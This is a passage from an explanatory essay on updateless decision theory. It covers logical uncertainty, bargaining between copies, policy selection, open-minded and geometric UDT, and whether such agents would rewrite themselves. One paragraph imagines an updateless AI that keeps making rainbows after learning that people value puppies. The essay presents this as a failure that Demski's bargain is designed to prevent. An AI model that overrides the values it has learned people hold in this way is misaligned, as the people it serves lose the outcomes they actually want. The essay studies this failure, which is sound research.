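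A commenter on the post pointed out a difference between digits and coins. When an updateless agent sees how a coin landed, it learns where it is among the possible worlds in its prior, and the list of worlds stays the same, whereas a proof about a digit can show that a world should never have been on the list. The commenter thought that this broke the theory's assumptions and that the agent probably shouldn't pay. That conclusion is reasonable for an agent that has always known the digit, but less convincing for one whose earlier self would have told it to pay.

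Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) applies the question to two agents, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. If a certain digit of pi is odd, the paperclip agent gains control of a universe that can hold either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, the staple agent gains control of one that can hold either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. While neither knows the digit, both prefer a deal in which whoever gains control makes what the other wants. Once they know it, the agent in control only loses by honouring the deal. Dai asked whether agents should bargain as though they knew less mathematics than they do.

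If so, they have to decide how much less. Anyone who can follow the question already knows some mathematics, so there is no natural state of complete ignorance to return to. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market whose prices improve over time, so that no easily computed betting strategy can keep exploiting them. But its early prices can be almost anything. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call the prior of such a reasoner "terrible". An agent that fixes its policy early therefore acts on more or less arbitrary beliefs, but if it waits, it may learn the digit before it has fixed a policy.

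### Where copies should start from

Copies have a more natural starting point than an agent choosing a policy for every possible world. They need only go back to the latest state of knowledge they still share. This includes everything they knew when they separated, plus anything both have since learned and treat as shared, like the newspaper in Nesov's spaceship example. If they go back further, they give up knowledge without gaining more control over each other.

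The copies also have to judge policies from the same starting point. Suppose that, years before the copying, the original thought the equipment in the colour game had only a 5% chance of delivering any money, but by the day of the copying it knew that the equipment always worked. The red copy uses its beliefs from that day, calculates that paying on both colours is worth $9, and pays. The blue copy uses the earlier belief, calculates that paying on both colours is worth 5% × $10 − $1 = −$0.50, and keeps its dollar. Red loses $1 and blue gains $10, although both were trying to follow a shared policy.

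The problem gets harder with three copies that separated at different times. To share a policy, all three must reason from what they knew before the earliest separation, so the two that separated last can't use what they learned together after the third split off. A copy with a faster computer must also ignore any conclusions that only it has had time to reach, or it will run into Dai's second-mover problem. Finnveden's result about successors suggests that returning to a common starting point won't restore a correlation that has already disappeared.

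### Letting an early stage choose

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposed a simple way to limit what an agent ignores. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy, which specifies how to act on the results of a much longer run. If the long run has *n* steps, the short one might have log *n*, so an agent with a million-step run would follow a policy it chose after about fourteen steps.

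In the mugging on pi, the early stage probably doesn't know the digit, so it can choose to pay. This approach also helps with Dai's second-mover problem, because the early stage hasn't simulated the other player and can still treat the two players' choices as correlated. But the agent can use its later calculations wherever the policy allows, much as the commuter uses the colour of the sky.

Demski still called the method a "dirty trick" that gives little insight. It works only if the early stage is sensible enough to choose well and ignorant enough to care about the right possibilities, and no general rule guarantees both. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why an even earlier stage couldn't decide how to use the early one. An agent can add any number of such stages, but *Predictable Exploration* notes that one of them must still come first and that the agent has to trust it.

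### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

An agent's prior may also leave out possibilities it hasn't yet conceived of. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and SMK, 2023) uses another game of chicken to show how an agent might handle them. This time Bob moves first, but he predicts Alice's policy perfectly and makes his best reply to it. If her policy is always to dare, he swerves and she gains $10. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she loses $10.

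However, some drivers might be reckless and dare no matter what Alice's policy is. Let *c* be her prior probability that Bob is one of them. With the payoffs in the table above, always daring is worth $10 × (1 − *c*) − $100 × *c*, while swerving when he dares is worth −$10. Swerving is therefore the better response if *c* is above 2/11, or about 18%.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of reckless drivers and has settled on always daring. Bob dares, which she had thought impossible, and she then realises that he might be reckless. A "closed-minded" updateless agent would keep to its policy and crash. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had if it had thought of reckless drivers at the start, and switches to the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides that *c* should have been 25%, she swerves.

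She still doesn't update on the fact that Bob dared. If she decides that *c* should have been 10%, always daring was worth −$1, which is better than −$10, so she dares. But only a reckless Bob would have dared against that policy, so she is bound to crash. Open-mindedness therefore protects her if she overlooked a possibility, but not if she gave it too little weight.

It can also make her easier to exploit. A normal Bob might dare so that she thinks of reckless drivers and swerves. She then loses $10, where a closed-minded agent would have gained $10. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this manipulation. They prefer the best policy, which seems sensible, since an agent that never reconsiders would crash whenever it met a reckless driver it hadn't imagined.

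### Bargaining between possible worlds

Demski extended open-mindedness to doubts about the prior itself. People don't know exactly what their prior is, or which prior they would endorse after more thought. Demski argues that they should therefore update as they learn which prior is right, even if they remain updateless about coin flips. This requires a standard for calling a prior right, beyond whether its predictions came true. One possible standard is whether the prior is fair to the worlds it contains.

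Suppose Omega will come five times with the same coin, and the agent has $500. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* treats the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain, and selects the policy that maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in each outcome.

| Times the agent would pay | Money in the world that gains | Money in the world that pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
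| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice and then refuse, whereas an agent that maximised expected money would pay all five times. This result matches the intuition that paying becomes foolish after a while, but it assumes that both worlds would get nothing without an agreement.

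*Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski's more concrete proposal, replaces that assumption. If there is no bargain between the possible worlds, the agent does what it would have done by updating, so any bargain must leave each hypothesis at least as well off as updating would. In the five muggings, updating would leave the agent with $500 however the coin landed. Paying can only make the agent worse off in the world where it pays, so it never pays. It would pay only if it also gained in that world from its policy of paying in the other, as in the symmetric mugging, where both sides gain $9,900. For copies, this means the red copy would give when the blue copy can give back, but when only red can choose, it would need some larger bargain to justify giving.

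Demski added this protection because of AIs that have to learn what people value. Suppose an AI thinks people are equally likely to value only puppies or only rainbows. A universe full of puppies is worth 90 units under the puppy hypothesis, and a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis. Under each hypothesis, what the AI would make in the world where the other is true counts just as much. Always making rainbows has an expected value of ½ × 200 = 100, while making what people want in each world has an expected value of only ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95. An updateless AI would therefore fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies. The bargain rules this out because, under the puppy hypothesis, an AI that updates produces 90 units of value and one that always makes rainbows produces none.

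A commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer if people's values were like that. Demski replied that people have true values they can't yet state, and would want an AI to follow those values whatever they turned out to be. On this view, the AI gives up 5 units of expected value as insurance. The method also has trouble with hypotheses that are exact opposites. Any change that helps one harms the other, so the bargain can never improve on updating, even for the other hypotheses.

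### Fewer possible worlds

The developer of UDT1.01, an algorithm presented in a LessWrong series that began in 2024, attributes the lack of progress to trying to handle every possible environment. The usual descriptions of UDT1.1 don't explain where its enormously detailed prior comes from.

The series borrows its remedy from learning theory, the mathematical study of what an agent can learn from limited data. Suppose someone wants to learn which strings of twenty binary digits have a certain property. If the property could be anything, they must check all 1,048,576 strings, because seeing some of them reveals nothing about the rest. But if the property depends only on the value of one digit, six well-chosen examples are enough to identify it. Similarly, an agent might learn how others respond to its policy if it could assume that their responses follow a fairly simple pattern.

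UDT1.01 therefore does not aim to find the best policy in every conceivable world. Like UDT1, it improves the agent's responses one at a time until no single change would improve the policy. Such an agent could still fail Dai's number game, so the approach relies on such worlds being uncommon, which may not be true for copies that have to divide work between them.

### Would the agent keep its own design?

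One argument for updatelessness is that any agent without it would want to rewrite itself. As late as 2024, Demski knew of no proof that an updateless agent wouldn't rewrite itself too, and suspected that one with a broad, poor prior would. Demski and colleagues then proved some basic results. In their terms, a design "tiles" if an agent with that design isn't motivated to change it, so the design repeats over time like tiles across a floor.

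Their theorem about UDT1.1 assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's expected utility depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it produces it. Suppose a robot could rewire itself to refuse Omega on Tuesday. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and refuse on Tuesday anyway. In a fair world, the two policies have the same expected utility. Every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

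Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because UDT1.1 makes all its decisions in one enormous calculation and so never has to trust a later self. They want a result for agents that can't foresee exactly what they will do. UDT1 is a better candidate, since it works out each response separately. They first prove that UDT1 also has no reason to modify itself, assuming that whenever one policy is at least as good as another overall, each act it recommends also looks at least as good by itself. This assumption excludes problems like the matching game with coloured cards, in which a UDT1 agent would want to turn itself into UDT1.1. But it also comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good, which the theorem was supposed to explain.

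Their main theorem requires the agent to reason about its own procedure. The agent knows that its later acts will come from UDT1, but not which acts those will be. Demski and colleagues make these further assumptions:

- Each act of self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
- Modifying a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it and then responding in the new way anyway.
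- The agent is certain that its best response to one observation remains best when it also takes account of its best unmodified response to another.
- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best act it could name now.

Under these conditions, UDT1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The last assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. They present their proofs as sketches, and the proofs also assume that the agent can reason consistently about its own expectations, which is difficult for any realistic agent.

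In the theorems, the agent evaluates every change by its existing prior, so the theorems offer no protection against a bad prior. An agent that gives too much weight to Lizard World will use the same weights to decide whether to rewrite itself, and if the assumptions hold, it will expect no gain from doing so.

To show what a better prior might do, Demski and colleagues add evidence to the counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees twenty practice tosses. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If all twenty practice tosses land heads, the probability of heads on the real toss is 21/22, or about 95%.

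If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same practice tosses, the agent should refuse, because paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages its prediction over all the practice tosses the agent could have seen, the agent should always pay, because paying after any one series also raises its chance of a reward in worlds where the tosses came out differently. So a good updateless agent acts as though it has updated on the practice tosses if Omega's prediction takes them into account, and not otherwise.

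Demski and colleagues hope an agent could treat its own calculations in the same way and so escape the arbitrary beliefs it began with, but they don't yet know how. It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer, and a complete description of its later beliefs would be too large for its earlier beliefs to cover. In a summary of open-minded updatelessness that Demski revised in May 2026, the aim is still to let an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it sees.
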